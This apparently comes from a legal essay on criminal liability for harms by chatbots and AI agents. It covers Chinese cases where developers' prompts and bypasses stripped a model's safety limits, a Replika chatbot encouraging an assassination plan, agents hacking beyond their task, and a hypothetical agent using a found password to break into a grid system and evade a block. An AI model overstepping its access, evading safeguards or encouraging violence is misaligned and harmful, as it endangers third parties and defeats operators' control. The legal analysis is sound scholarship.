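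The app went online in June 2023. Its makers promoted it with a ranking of popular characters and rewards for the people who wrote them. 扬子晚报's *国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026) reports from the trial judgment that the app eventually had about 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of whom had paid a total of 3.63 million yuan (roughly $520,000). After a user complained, police arrested Wang and Li in April 2024 and the service closed. In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai sentenced one of them to four years in prison and the other to 18 months.

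The court convicted them under Article 363 of China's Criminal Law, which punishes people who produce or disseminate obscene material for profit. The offence requires intent, so negligence would not have been enough. Under Article 14 of the same code, a person commits an offence intentionally if he knows that his conduct will have a harmful result and either hopes for that result or lets it happen. Letting the result happen resembles conditional intent in German law, where a person sees a danger and resigns himself to it.

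### What the sample and the prompts proved

The police randomly sampled 150 paying users and judged 3,618 of their 12,495 chat segments (29 per cent) obscene. Only nine of the users had no obscene segments. Anyone who read a dozen of these segments at random would have had a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one obscene one. Wang and Li could hardly call such output a rare malfunction that their tests had missed.

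But the sample covers only paying users, some of whom may have been paying for exactly this. It also doesn't show why the app produced this output or whether its makers knew. The court relied on the system prompts for that. ComplexDiscovery's *When AI Becomes Accomplice* quotes two of the instructions, which told the model that "explicit sexual content is allowed" and that it could be "unconstrained by morality, ethics, or law". Someone who writes such instructions has a very good idea of what kind of output to expect, even if they can't predict a single sentence of it.

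The court also considered the makers' review process, which covered only the characters' background stories, not their conversations with users. According to ComplexDiscovery, this gap broke China's 2023 rules on generative AI services. It also made it harder for the defendants to say that they had tried to keep obscene material out.

Wang's lawyer, Zhou Xiaoyang, argued that the prompts were meant to make conversations livelier and to meet users' emotional needs. He said the foreign models were already prone to explicit replies, so the obscenity came from models the defendants had neither made nor controlled. He asked the court to hear AI experts and to run an experiment on whether the same prompts necessarily lead to pornographic chats.

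An experiment of that sort would have been a good idea. If the model produced far less obscene text without the two instructions, they were clearly a cause of it. If it produced just as much, the trial court's finding that the prompts had made continuous obscene output possible would look weak. But the argument is risky for the defence, because if Wang knew that the model readily wrote sexual text, told it that such text was allowed and did not read the results, he had more reason to foresee what happened. The argument works best for someone who did not know what the model was like. Asking whether the prompts *necessarily* lead to pornography also sets the bar too high, since someone who loosens a safeguard can be responsible for the result even if it does not follow every time.

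### Producing or disseminating

The Chinese authorities had trouble deciding what crime this was. The label changed at almost every stage of Wang's case, according to 刘 (2026), in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*, a Beijing News report:

| Stage | Alleged or proved offence |
|---|---|
| Police open a case against the app | Illegal use of information networks |
| Police detain Wang | Producing obscene material for profit |
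| Prosecutors approve the arrest | Producing and disseminating it, and illegal use of information networks |
| Police refer the case to prosecutors | Producing it, and illegal use of information networks |
| Prosecutors bring the charge | Disseminating it |
| Trial court convicts, September 2025 | Producing it |
| Appeal court decides, December 2026 | Producing and disseminating it |

Saying that the makers "produced" the text treats the crime as their own act and the model as their instrument, while saying that they only "disseminated" it allows that somebody or something else could have produced it. Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, argued instead that the makers were at most helpers, and questioned why they should be liable when nobody had charged the users. Xu Hao, a Beijing lawyer, replied that although each chat looked private, the platform was open to the public.

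At the first appeal hearing, on 14 January 2026, the Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court adjourned to consider whether it needed experts to explain the technology. It sat again in May, and on 3 December it found both defendants guilty of producing and disseminating. It left their sentences unchanged, and the judgment is final. The first press reports did not give the court's reasons, so it is not clear how it assessed the argument about the underlying models.

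A second Chinese court has explained more fully why a user's part in the output does not excuse the maker. The defendants in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, were a former core programmer at a large games company, whom the press calls Zheng, and five others. They bypassed a model's safety limits and sold a service that wrote erotic chats and turned them into pictures. In about half a year it made more than 370,000 still images and 6,000 animated ones, but earned only $24,000. 法治日报's *训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026) reports that examiners found over 9,000 obscene images in a sample of 12,500 stills.

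Zheng's side pointed out that users had picked the characters and typed the instructions. The court answered that users could act only within a framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants had real control over what the model produced, so their conduct was a direct cause of it. It sentenced the six defendants to terms ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months, and nobody appealed. The presiding judge, Zhu Zhanglin, said that courts should give less weight to the number of images when sentencing in such cases, because AI can produce them with little effort.

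These convictions offer little guidance on developers who try to prevent harmful output and fail, because both sets of defendants deliberately removed limits that somebody else had put on a model in order to sell what it produced. They did not know which obscene sentences or pictures would appear, but they had set up a system to provide them, so unpredictability was a weak defence. The cases show that a maker can criminally intend a type of output, and that a prosecutor can prove this from the maker's own written instructions. Most commercial chatbots are instructed to refuse such requests, so the same kind of evidence would help their makers' defence.

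### The investigation of OpenAI

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. On 21 April 2026 the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI in connection with the shooting (Burg 2026, *OpenAI Under Criminal Investigation*). OpenAI is accused of facilitating the attack, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*.

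Uthmeier sued OpenAI on 1 June. The criminal investigation was still open in early September, when he also proposed a state law penalising companies whose chatbots abet crimes (Rohrer (2026), in *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida*). On 28 September he asked a judge to stop OpenAI temporarily from developing new models until it had added safety measures (Kveglis (2026), in *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). This request was part of the June lawsuit (Rohrer (2026), in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). Such an injunction does not require proof of a crime, and prosecutors do not seem to have charged OpenAI with one as of late September.

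A Florida prosecution would be harder than the Chinese ones because of where the user comes in. In Yuyao the users acted first, by typing a request, and the crime was complete once the obscene picture existed. An answer about guns is normally legal. The crime in Florida was the shooting, which another person carried out after the chatbot had finished answering. (The GUARD Act, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would bring American law closer to the Chinese approach by making it a crime to offer certain chatbots to minors.)

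Prosecutors could argue that OpenAI was an accomplice to the gunman's murders in the shooting, which would require proof of intent. Or they could argue that the company itself committed manslaughter by carelessly helping him. They would then have to prove that OpenAI caused the deaths, but not that it acted with intent.

### Complicity and intent

Florida law treats anyone who aids, abets, counsels or otherwise procures a crime as if they had committed it. Under the state's standard jury instruction, the helper must also have consciously intended the crime to happen, and must have done or said something that was meant to encourage or assist it and did.

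Very little help or encouragement is enough if the intent is there. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) cites the English case *Gianetto* (1997). In the court's example, a man tells a husband that he intends to kill the husband's wife, and the husband encourages him sufficiently by replying "oh goody".

In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told Sarai, a chatbot companion he had created on the app Replika, that he was an assassin. It answered, "I'm impressed." When he said that he planned to assassinate the Queen, it called this "very wise", and when he doubted whether he could get in, it told him that he could. He was carrying a crossbow when police arrested him in the grounds of a royal residence. Krook reports that the judge thought the chatbot's encouragement was partly why Chail committed the crime, and argues that a human who had written those messages would probably have been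 guilty as an accessory.

However, no human wrote them. A chatbot is not a legal person, so it cannot be an accomplice, and its words do not prove what the people who released it wanted. As far as the case shows, nobody at Replika knew of Chail's plan or hoped that he would carry it out. Florida's prosecutors face the same problem. Even if every answer ChatGPT gave the gunman would have incriminated a human adviser, they would still need to prove that someone at OpenAI meant to help him.

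American prosecutors have tried to show such an intent from the way a company does business. The Just Security guide contrasts the cases of Backpage, a website full of prostitution advertisements, and the courier FedEx. Backpage's employees edited the advertisements to disguise what they offered and coached advertisers on how to get past the site's moderators. Two of its officers pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted three more. FedEx allegedly kept delivering drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but it treated them like any other customer. The government dropped that case four days into the trial. The guide concludes that knowledge and indifference are generally not enough. It cites *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case in which the U.S. Supreme Court required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in someone else's wrong.

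Just Security lists three differences between the two companies: how detailed their help was, whether it was useful mainly to criminals, and whether the company had designed its business around criminals. OpenAI looks like FedEx on the last two, since it offers the same ChatGPT to everyone and nearly all users use it lawfully. The first is less straightforward. A chatbot tailors its answer to each question, so its help can be far more detailed than delivering a parcel. But detailed help is evidence of intent because a person who puts in that much effort presumably wants the plan to succeed. A model's detailed answers take no such effort, and nobody at the company chose to give them to this particular user.

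Some states have a lesser offence that does not require the helper to want the crime. In New York, for example, a person can be guilty of criminal facilitation if he believes he is probably helping someone who intends to commit a crime. That would cover a human adviser who did not care what happened, but it would cover a chatbot company only if someone there believed this about a particular user, which is unlikely unless an employee had read the user's messages.

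OpenAI might also rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. The protection applies to information that comes from "another information content provider". ChatGPT writes its own answers, so this looks like a poor defence, although ComplexDiscovery notes that the line between hosting and publishing is still unsettled for AI.

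### The gunman's choice and the chain of causation

A manslaughter charge would not require proof of intent. In Florida, a person can commit manslaughter by causing a death through culpable negligence, which the standard jury instruction describes as conduct that the person must have known, or reasonably should have known, was likely to cause death or great bodily injury. OpenAI could reply that the gunman's decision to shoot broke the chain of causation between ChatGPT's answers and the deaths.

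The English decision in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007) would support this reply. Simon Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to Marco Bosque, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords quashed Kennedy's manslaughter conviction because Bosque was an adult of sound mind who had freely chosen to inject. The injection was foreseeable, since a man who asks for a syringe of heroin is very likely to use it, but that did not help the prosecution. The Lords quoted the legal scholar Glanville Williams, who had argued that urging a person to do something, or telling him it is his duty, may make him much more likely to do it but does not *cause* him to do it. On that view, even Sarai did not cause Chail's crime.

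The prosecution based its manslaughter charge against Kennedy on his supply of the heroin, which was itself a crime. A charge of gross negligence manslaughter can succeed despite the victim's choice if the defendant had a duty to act afterwards. In *Evans*, decided two years later, the defendant, like Kennedy, had obtained heroin for someone who injected it herself. The defendant was guilty because she saw the victim, her half-sister, getting worse and did not get help. A chatbot company would be in a comparable position only if it had learned of the danger in time to act and a court was willing to hold that it owed a duty to strangers.

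The best precedent for the prosecution comes from Michigan. In November 2021 James Crumbley bought his 15-year-old son a pistol, and four days later the boy killed four students at Oxford High School. On the morning of the shooting, a teacher found the boy's drawing of a gun and a bleeding body, beside the words "The thoughts won't stop. Help me." The school called in James and his wife Jennifer, who did not take their son home or mention the pistol.

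The parents argued that their son's crime broke the chain of causation. In *People v. Crumbley* (2023), the Michigan Court of Appeals agreed that another person's intentional crime usually does, but held that a reasonably foreseeable crime does not, and that a jury could find this one reasonably foreseeable. The judges stressed that the facts were unusual and that the general rule still applied. In 2024, separate juries convicted the mother and the father of involuntary manslaughter.

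Neither decision binds a Florida court, but *Crumbley* shows what would make another person's crime foreseeable enough. The Crumbleys knew one particular boy, had seen signs that he was in a violent state of mind, and had given him the weapon. He was also a child in their care, so they had a legal duty to control him. OpenAI surely foresees that a few of its millions of users will be planning a killing. Every gun seller has general knowledge of this kind, and if it were enough, a seller would be guilty of manslaughter whenever a customer committed murder.

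The prosecution would have a much stronger case if it could find an equivalent of the drawing. If ChatGPT's filters had flagged the gunman's messages, and an employee had read them, recognised a plan to shoot people and left the account open, then someone at the company could have foreseen the murders. If the filters had flagged the messages but nobody had read them, OpenAI would have a better defence to recklessness, though a jury might well find it negligent for leaving flagged messages unread.

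The prosecution would also have to prove that the gunman would not have killed those people without what ChatGPT told him. Directions for loading a gun are easy to find elsewhere, and a man who owns one can probably work it out. Encouragement is more dangerous, especially for someone who is hesitating, but its effect is harder to prove. A prosecutor would have to satisfy a jury beyond reasonable doubt that the gunman would have changed his mind without it. Given how strictly the English court treated a one-in-ten doubt in *Broughton*, this could be as difficult as the argument about free choice.

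### When no user makes the choice

These obstacles largely disappear when an AI agent does the harm alone. If an agent switches off a patient's ventilator, no free and informed human decision comes between the company's release of the agent and the death. The agent's "choice" should not break the chain of causation any more than Bane's did when he dragged Knoller across the lobby. Complicity would not be an issue either, because there would be no guilty person to assist.

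On the other hand, the company loses the warning that a chatbot user's messages can give. The user has to type what he wants, so the company can train the model to refuse, search the conversation for threats or close the account. When an agent goes wrong by itself, the first sign of danger may be the harm itself, or an odd line in a log that nobody reads. It may therefore be easier to prove that the company caused a death, but harder to prove that it was aware of the risk.

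Krook describes a case between these two, in which an agent hires a person. A website called RentAHuman already lets AI agents advertise physical jobs for people. Suppose a user gives an agent a credit card and a lawful goal, and the agent goes beyond its instructions and pays a courier to deliver a parcel that turns out to be dangerous. The courier thinks the parcel is harmless. Krook points out that perhaps nobody involved has a guilty mind.

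The courier would not break the chain of causation, because a person who does not know what he is carrying has not made an informed choice to hurt anyone. A prosecutor could therefore charge the people who released the agent, but would have to prove that they were reckless or criminally negligent in releasing it. If the courier had smelled petrol and delivered the parcel anyway, he might have broken the chain, and he would be much easier to prosecute than they would.

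## Offences proposed for AI developers

Hacking laws require intent, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face. Legislators and scholars have proposed several offences that could apply to a company in that position, or to one whose chatbot urges a child to self-harm. The proposals differ mainly in how much fault a prosecutor must prove and whether someone must have been harmed.

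### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced this bill on 1 October 2026, the day after a Senate hearing about rogue AI agents. The bill would make operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). In the headline of his press release, carried by Targeted News Service, Murphy threatened developers with prison if they did not put safety first.

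According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent was able to hack, and had failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would "recklessly" cause damage or loss. This test is less clear, because the law does not recognise an agent as having a mental state.

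Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) gives a simpler account of what Hawley had planned two days earlier. Users would be liable for reckless deployment, which is probably what the operators' test means. But the article also says that AI firms would be liable for reckless *design*, which is harder to prove than "should have known". A company that should have known of its agent's abilities may never have thought about them, in which case it was not reckless.

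If the "should have known" version is right, the bill would remove the two main obstacles to charging OpenAI. The prosecution would not have to show that anyone intended the agents to enter Hugging Face's servers. It also would not matter much that the warnings of May and June had gone to different teams, because OpenAI certainly knew that its agents could hack. The trial would be about whether a sandbox with an internet connection that agents had already abused was a reasonable safeguard.

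Under the same test, Anthropic's honest mistake about its unsealed environments would not be a sufficient defence, because a jury could ask why nobody had checked them. The bill would also discourage companies from avoiding tests to stay ignorant, since a jury could still find that a developer should have known of its agent's hacking ability even if it had never measured it.

This version may set the threshold for fault too low. A developer could be guilty for falling a little short of reasonable safeguards, while criminal negligence normally requires a gross departure. Murphy has said that executives might go to prison, and a legislature that wants this should say whether ordinary carelessness is enough. It should also say whether executives must be personally at fault or can be held responsible for the company's failure under something like the *Park* rule.

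Leonard Bailey, the former Justice Department official who would not use the present Act against OpenAI, doubts that amending it would help because, Johnson reports, hacking laws are supposed to be neutral between technologies. That objection is more about how an amendment is worded than about whether to pass one, since Congress could punish anyone who recklessly releases a program that breaks into other people's computers, whether the program is an AI agent or a worm like Morris's.

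Georgetown professor Paul Ohm told the hearing that the need to prove intent limits what criminal law can do here, and encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. Most of the Republicans on the subcommittee were more concerned about falling behind China. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

### The GUARD Act

Hawley is also the main sponsor of the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and create two crimes. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to his office's *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026).

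The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026) prints both the original bill and the committee's replacement, which would create two crimes. The first is making a chatbot publicly available "knowing or with reckless disregard for the fact" that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct, describes such conduct to them erotically or shows them certain sexual material. The second requires the same mental state and covers making available a chatbot that "solicits, induces, or coerces" minors to commit suicide, self-injury, imminent violence or homicide. Each crime carries a fine of up to $250,000 per offence and no prison term. The clauses that create the crimes list no defence.

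The offence does not require a child to be harmed. If a chatbot tells a 14-year-old to cut herself and she closes the app instead, the chatbot has still solicited self-injury. Prosecutors therefore avoid the questions of causation that make a case over the Florida shooting difficult.

The committee narrowed the bill. The original also punished people who designed or developed a chatbot, but the new version covers only those who make one publicly available, so it would not apply to internal use. The offence concerning violence now protects only minors instead of users of any age, so it would not help prosecutors in Florida, where the gunman was an adult.

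The third change is to the sexual offence, which originally covered a company that was reckless about whether its chatbot "poses a risk" of soliciting minors. Recklessness already means awareness of a risk, so the company would have been guilty if it was aware of a risk that its chatbot posed a risk. Almost any general chatbot poses some such risk, and almost any developer knows it. The committee's version instead covers a company that disregarded the possibility that its chatbot actually solicits minors.

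Even this can be hard to apply to a system whose output varies. Suppose a chatbot has ten million conversations a year with minors and encourages self-harm in one in a million, or about ten a year. The company has seen two of these in its logs and has retrained the model, but expects a few more. It knows that the chatbot solicits minors in this sense, yet its safeguards may be the best available. Under the Model Penal Code's definition of recklessness, the company could argue that the remaining risk was justified. That argument would not help against the word "knowing", which has no exception for justified risks. The text also doesn't make clear whether the company has committed one offence, by offering the chatbot, or ten.

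The definition of a chatbot covers software that "generates responses that are not fully predetermined" and can talk about a wide range of subjects. A company could hardly defend itself by saying that it had not determined the response in advance, because the definition excludes software whose responses are all fixed in advance.

In September 2026, James Uthmeier proposed a Florida law against companies whose chatbots abet crimes. Abetting normally requires intent, so the law would add little unless it accepted a lesser mental state. If it required no mental state at all, a company could be guilty because its chatbot had explained how a gun works to a customer who seemed harmless. A fairer version would punish a company that received a clear warning about a particular user and recklessly left the account open.

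### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban ASI (artificial superintelligence) Act in September 2026. Forkast reports that it would permanently prohibit superintelligent AI and temporarily pause advanced AI development. According to Common Dreams, it would bar developers from building systems that surpass human cognition and performance. Offenders would face up to 20 years in prison.

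One proposed offence is building an AI system that surpasses people, whether or not the system has harmed anyone. Parliament's ban on breeding pit bulls likewise doesn't depend on whether a dog has hurt anyone. But a breeder can see what kind of dog he is breeding, whereas a developer that trains a larger model than its last one may not know how capable the model is until training has finished, when the developer may already have committed the crime. Models also surpass people at some tasks and fail at others, so a jury would need to know which tasks count.

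Because a conviction could bring 20 years in prison, an American court would probably follow *Staples* and require proof that the developer knew of the features that made its system illegal. A legislature could make the ban easier to obey by basing it on something a company can measure beforehand, such as the computing power used in training. But such a limit would also ban some harmless systems and miss any dangerous ones that need less computing power.

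### Missing safety measures in Italy and Singapore

Article 24 of Italy's Law 132/2025, in force since 10 October 2025, requires the government to create crimes of failing to adopt or update safety measures when producing, marketing or professionally using AI systems. These crimes must cover negligent as well as intentional failures. The government had 12 months to define them by decree, and prosecutors cannot charge anyone with them until it does.

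The omission must create a concrete danger to life, to public or individual safety, or to national security, but nobody has to be hurt. If a company forgot to limit the doses that its agent could set on hospital drug pumps, it could be guilty as soon as it connected the agent to patients' pumps. OpenAI's failure to contain its agents in July would probably not be such a crime, because it endangered data, not anybody's safety.

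Article 24 also instructs the government to clarify when individuals and companies are responsible for offences involving AI, taking into account how much control they actually had over the system. That should help someone like Rafaela Vasquez, Uber's safety driver, who had no say in whether the automatic brakes were on.

In a 2021 report setting out options for reform, the Law Reform Committee of the Singapore Academy of Law discussed an earlier proposal for crimes of rashly or negligently creating or using a computer program that causes harm. The people responsible for the program would also have a duty to take reasonable steps to stop the harm once it appeared. This duty would apply even if nobody had predicted the harm, so it would suit a case like OpenAI's decision to restart its tests.

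Another option in the report was to copy workplace safety law. The legislature would name in advance the company responsible for each type of system, and that company would have to take all reasonably practicable precautions. Under workplace safety law, an employer who leaves a saw unguarded can be guilty even if no one is hurt, and the prosecution need not identify which manager knew about it. This approach would be harder to apply to AI agents. Factory inspectors have had more than a century to work out how to guard a saw, but there is much less agreement on which precautions are practicable for AI agents.

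### Postericide

In a 2017 article, *Endangering humanity*, the political theorist Catriona McKinnon proposed a crime on a much larger scale, called postericide. It would be an international crime, committed by intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity. McKinnon had climate change much in mind, but the definition is general enough to cover releasing a dangerous AI system.

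The proposed offence is one of endangerment, and has to be, because nobody would be left to hold a trial after human extinction. Under its present rules, the International Criminal Court tries only individuals, so the defendants would be executives, scientists or officials, not companies.

A prosecutor would have some evidence that the heads of AI companies are aware of the danger. In 2023 several of them signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But an executive can believe that AI in general might end in disaster without believing that the model his company is about to release could cause it. The judges would also have to decide what "fit to" means. If expert estimates of the chance that a system will destroy humanity range from nearly zero to one in ten, it is not obvious whether releasing it is "fit to" bring about extinction,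 or who should decide. The crime remains an academic proposal until states agree to it by treaty.

### Failure to prevent harm

*Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) proposes an offence designed specifically for incidents like OpenAI's. The offence follows a type of British crime known as "failure to prevent". Darryl Slabe, who designed it, is a research fellow at ERA Cambridge and a former lawyer and policy adviser in Australia.

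In Britain a company commits an offence if it fails to prevent bribery, tax evasion or fraud by someone acting for it. The newest offence, in section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, concerns fraud and applies to large organisations. The prosecution must prove that a person associated with the organisation committed fraud intending to benefit it. The organisation is then guilty, even if no director knew of the fraud, unless it proves on the balance of probabilities that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

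The defence can fail even for a company that reports the offence. Skansen Interiors, a London refurbishment firm with about 30 employees, reported its former managing director for bribery. It argued that so small a firm did not need elaborate rules against bribes, but a jury convicted it in 2018.

Slabe's offence has two elements:

- An AI system did something that caused harm above a threshold fixed by statute.
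- The defendant developed the system and deployed it, which includes using it inside the company.

The prosecution need not show that the AI system knew or intended anything. The company has a due diligence defence, much like the one in Canadian law. It escapes conviction if it proves that it took reasonable precautions to prevent its system from causing such harm, or from materially assisting or encouraging it. Slabe describes this as a negligence offence in substance, with the burden of proof reversed. He thinks the company should bear that burden because it has the evidence.

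He finds support for this in American law. *Dotterweich* and *Park* also separated the act from the fault, although they concerned individual officers. Congress has since made it a crime for a bank to wilfully fail to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme, and TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 in a case about such a failure. A court that convicted an AI company could order it to withdraw a model, or put it on probation and require it to build a better safety programme under supervision.

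Slabe considered making the offence strict liability but decided against it. He is sympathetic to the legal scholar Gabriel Weil's view that AI developers should pay for the damage they cause however careful they were, as keepers of wild animals do. But he thinks convicting a company that can prove it did everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction should express. He would keep strict liability for simpler duties, such as reporting on time.

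### The AI system as an employee

Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, would change how the law attributes crimes to companies instead of creating a new crime. He argues that *respondeat superior*, the American rule that makes a company guilty of crimes its employees commit in its service, dates from a time when only humans could act for a company. As companies replace employees with software, they escape liability for what those employees might have done.

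His solution is to treat some software like an employee. An "employed algorithm" is one that a company substantially controls and substantially benefits from. If the algorithm does something that would make the company guilty had a human employee done it, the company is guilty.

Most crimes also require a mental state, which an AI system may not have in any ordinary sense. Diamantis would let a court infer one from a pattern of harmful behaviour. An employee who enters the wrong customer's account once may have slipped, but if he does it every time it brings in money, a jury will conclude that he does it on purpose. On this view, a court could draw the same conclusion about an AI agent without deciding whether it is conscious.

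This proposal would make a legal rule of Ohm's thought experiment, in which "AI agent" is replaced with "OpenAI employee". The table compares it with the other proposals.

| Proposal | Conduct | Harm required | Fault and defence | Penalty and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act: developers | Failing to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place | Hacking by the agent | Knew or should have known that the agent could hack | Prison possible, and civil liability; Senate bill |
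| AI Agent Accountability Act: operators | Deploying an agent that hacks | Damage or loss | Probably recklessness | Prison possible, and civil liability; Senate bill |
| GUARD Act | Offering the public a chatbot that engages minors sexually or urges them to self-harm or violence | None beyond what the chatbot says or shows | Knowledge or reckless disregard | Fine of up to $250,000 per offence; approved by a Senate committee |
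| Ban ASI Act | Building superintelligent AI | None | Building the system is itself the wrong | Up to 20 years in prison; bill in Congress |
| Italy's Law 132/2025 | Omitting or not updating safety measures | Concrete danger to life, safety or national security | Intent or negligence | Law in force, but the crimes depend on a government decree |
| Singapore's options | Careless creation or use of a program, failing to stop its harm, or failing to take practicable precautions | Depends on the option | Rashness, negligence or lack of reasonable steps | Options in a 2021 report |
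| Postericide | Conduct fit to bring about near extinction | None | Intent or recklessness | Academic proposal for an international crime |
| Slabe's offence | Developing and deploying a system that causes harm | Above a statutory threshold | No fault to prove; due diligence defence | Conviction, court orders and probation for the company; academic proposal |
| Diamantis's rule | Whatever would be a crime if an employee did it | Whatever that crime requires | That crime's mental state, inferred from the system's behaviour | That crime's penalty; academic proposal |

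### A blackout under both designs

Suppose a company called Halden develops an AI agent and uses it in its own offices. A manager tells the agent to reduce the electricity bill of Halden's data centre. The agent finds a grid engineer's password in an old email, logs in to the local network's control system and changes the supply schedule so that Halden can draw more power when it is cheap. A nearby district loses power for six hours, and its shops and warehouses lose $4 million of stock. Nobody at Halden knew what the agent was doing. Halden would probably be innocent under the present Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because no human intended the access.

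Under Diamantis's rule, the agent counts as an employee because Halden can instruct it, can switch it off and benefits from its work. The agent was doing its assigned job and trying to save Halden money. A human employee who knowingly used someone else's password to do this would be guilty of hacking, so the court would have to decide whether the agent did the equivalent. If the agent's log contains a note that the password belongs to somebody else, and the agent has borrowed passwords five times before, the court could infer that the access was intentional. If the log contains no such note and this was the first time, the prosecution would have much more trouble proving intent.

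Under Slabe's offence, the court would not need to interpret the log. If the statutory threshold were $1 million, the harm the agent caused would exceed it, and Halden, as both developer and deployer, would have to prove that it took reasonable precautions. It might show that it had tested the agent for misuse of passwords, blocked it from logging in to outside systems and required a person to approve any exception. It might also show that the agent got round the block through a flaw nobody knew about. A jury might well acquit on that evidence. Under Diamantis's rule, the same evidence would not affect guilt, because a company is also responsible for employees who disobey instructions.

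In a variant of this case, the agent never touches the grid's computers. It saves money by switching the entire data centre off and on as the price changes, and one of these surges trips the local network. An employee who did this innocently would have committed no crime, so under Diamantis's rule Halden has committed none either. Slabe's offence would apply as before, since the harm is the same and Halden would still have to prove that it had been careful.

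### Objections to Slabe's offence

The second version of the blackout shows that the offence does not require any wrongful act by the system. I would call this a defect in most contexts and a strength in a few.

The British offences require an underlying fraud or bribery, which is wrong whoever commits it. Slabe drops this requirement so that prosecutors do not have to show that an AI system's behaviour meets the elements of a crime. But useful products often cause harm. A diagnostic system that finds more tumours than any doctor will still miss some, and a trading agent can cost its rivals millions by lawfully outbidding them. Unless the statute defines harm carefully, developers would have to prove their innocence after ordinary accidents or competition.

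The reversed burden of proof is another difficulty, at least in the United States, where the prosecution must prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a state to make a murder defendant prove a defence of extreme emotional disturbance, but warned that there were limits on legislatures' power to shift the burden in this way. Slabe's offence has a fair chance of being upheld, because it applies to companies and lack of care is not formally one of its elements. A defendant would argue that the prosecution should have to prove lack of care, because nothing else makes the conduct blameworthy.

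Slabe's claim that a responsible company "would have little to worry about" is too optimistic while nobody agrees on what reasonable precautions are. A jury that has just heard about a blackout will easily think of one more test that Halden could have run. An AI offence would need guidance like the British government's on preventing fraud, and regulators would have to revise it often.

The offence applies only to a company that both developed and deployed the system, so it would not cover an operator that bought a model from someone else and removed its safeguards, much as the makers of Alien Chat did. It also requires harm above a threshold, so it would not cover a near miss. Even the attack on Hugging Face might not qualify, depending on where the legislature set the threshold.

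Slabe accepts that offences of this kind rarely produce convictions. He argues that their purpose is to change how companies behave, and a company that expects to have to prove that it took precautions has a reason to take them and keep records.

### Objections to Diamantis's rule

Slabe calls the rule elegant but objects that it ignores a company's safeguards, so a careful Halden would be as guilty as a careless one. Diamantis could answer that American law already treats companies this way when a human employee breaks the rules, and that precautions still count later, when prosecutors decide whether to bring charges and judges set the fine. This is a fair defence of the rule's consistency with existing law, but a less persuasive reason to extend a harsh rule to systems that nobody can fully predict, since a company can at least interview its employees and expect them to fear prison.

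Slabe's other main objection is that the mental state would be hard to prove. Investigators would need to establish a pattern of behaviour, which can be slow and expensive. A pattern is also least likely to exist for the first serious incident, which may be the worst. If courts relied on the agent's written reasoning instead, companies would have an incentive to keep less of it.

The test of control and benefit raises the question of whose employee the agent is. If Halden sold its agent to a hospital, the hospital would give the agent daily instructions and benefit from its work. The hospital might then be guilty of the agent's crimes, although Halden had trained the agent and knew far more about its faults. Diamantis's test could make both of them employers, since Halden would be earning fees and might still be able to switch the agent off. But a developer that published its model for anyone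 to download would give up that control and so avoid much of its liability, even if publishing it made the model more dangerous.

A legislature could combine the two designs. The prosecution would have to prove that the company's agent had done something the law forbids a human employee to do, such as entering a computer without permission, but not what the agent intended. The company could defend itself by proving due diligence, so the careful version of Halden would have a defence to the break-in. The offence would not cover the trading agent that merely outbids its rivals, or the power surge. A prosecutor who thought Halden had been grossly careless about the surge would still need one of the general offences.

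## Does unpredictability excuse the developer?

The careful company in the blackout example could point to its precautions. For a company that had taken few, the obvious defence is that nobody could have foreseen what its agent did. Knoller's version of this argument failed, but a developer's is stronger because an AI system is harder to predict than a large dog.

### The argument from foresight

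A developer is reckless only if he consciously disregards a risk, and even negligence requires that the harm was foreseeable. If a system's behaviour surprises everyone, its developer seems to be neither reckless nor negligent. Krook traces this reasoning to Andreas Matthias, who coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. Matthias thought society would have to choose between banning such machines and accepting that nobody is responsible for some of the things they do.

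In *AI Systems and Criminal Liability* (2024), Sachoulidou considers the question under continental European criminal law. Intent, even in the weak form of dolus eventualis, requires both knowledge and will. Someone who uses an AI system may know in the abstract that it could do damage, but Sachoulidou, following the German scholar Susanne Beck, doubts that this amounts to intent. Negligence depends on whether that particular person could have foreseen the harm in the specific circumstances. Where a system's own learning makes the harm unpredictable, Sachoulidou thinks the rules on negligence should not be stretched until somebody is guilty, because that would use a human being as a means of reducing impunity and because criminal law has never covered every harm.

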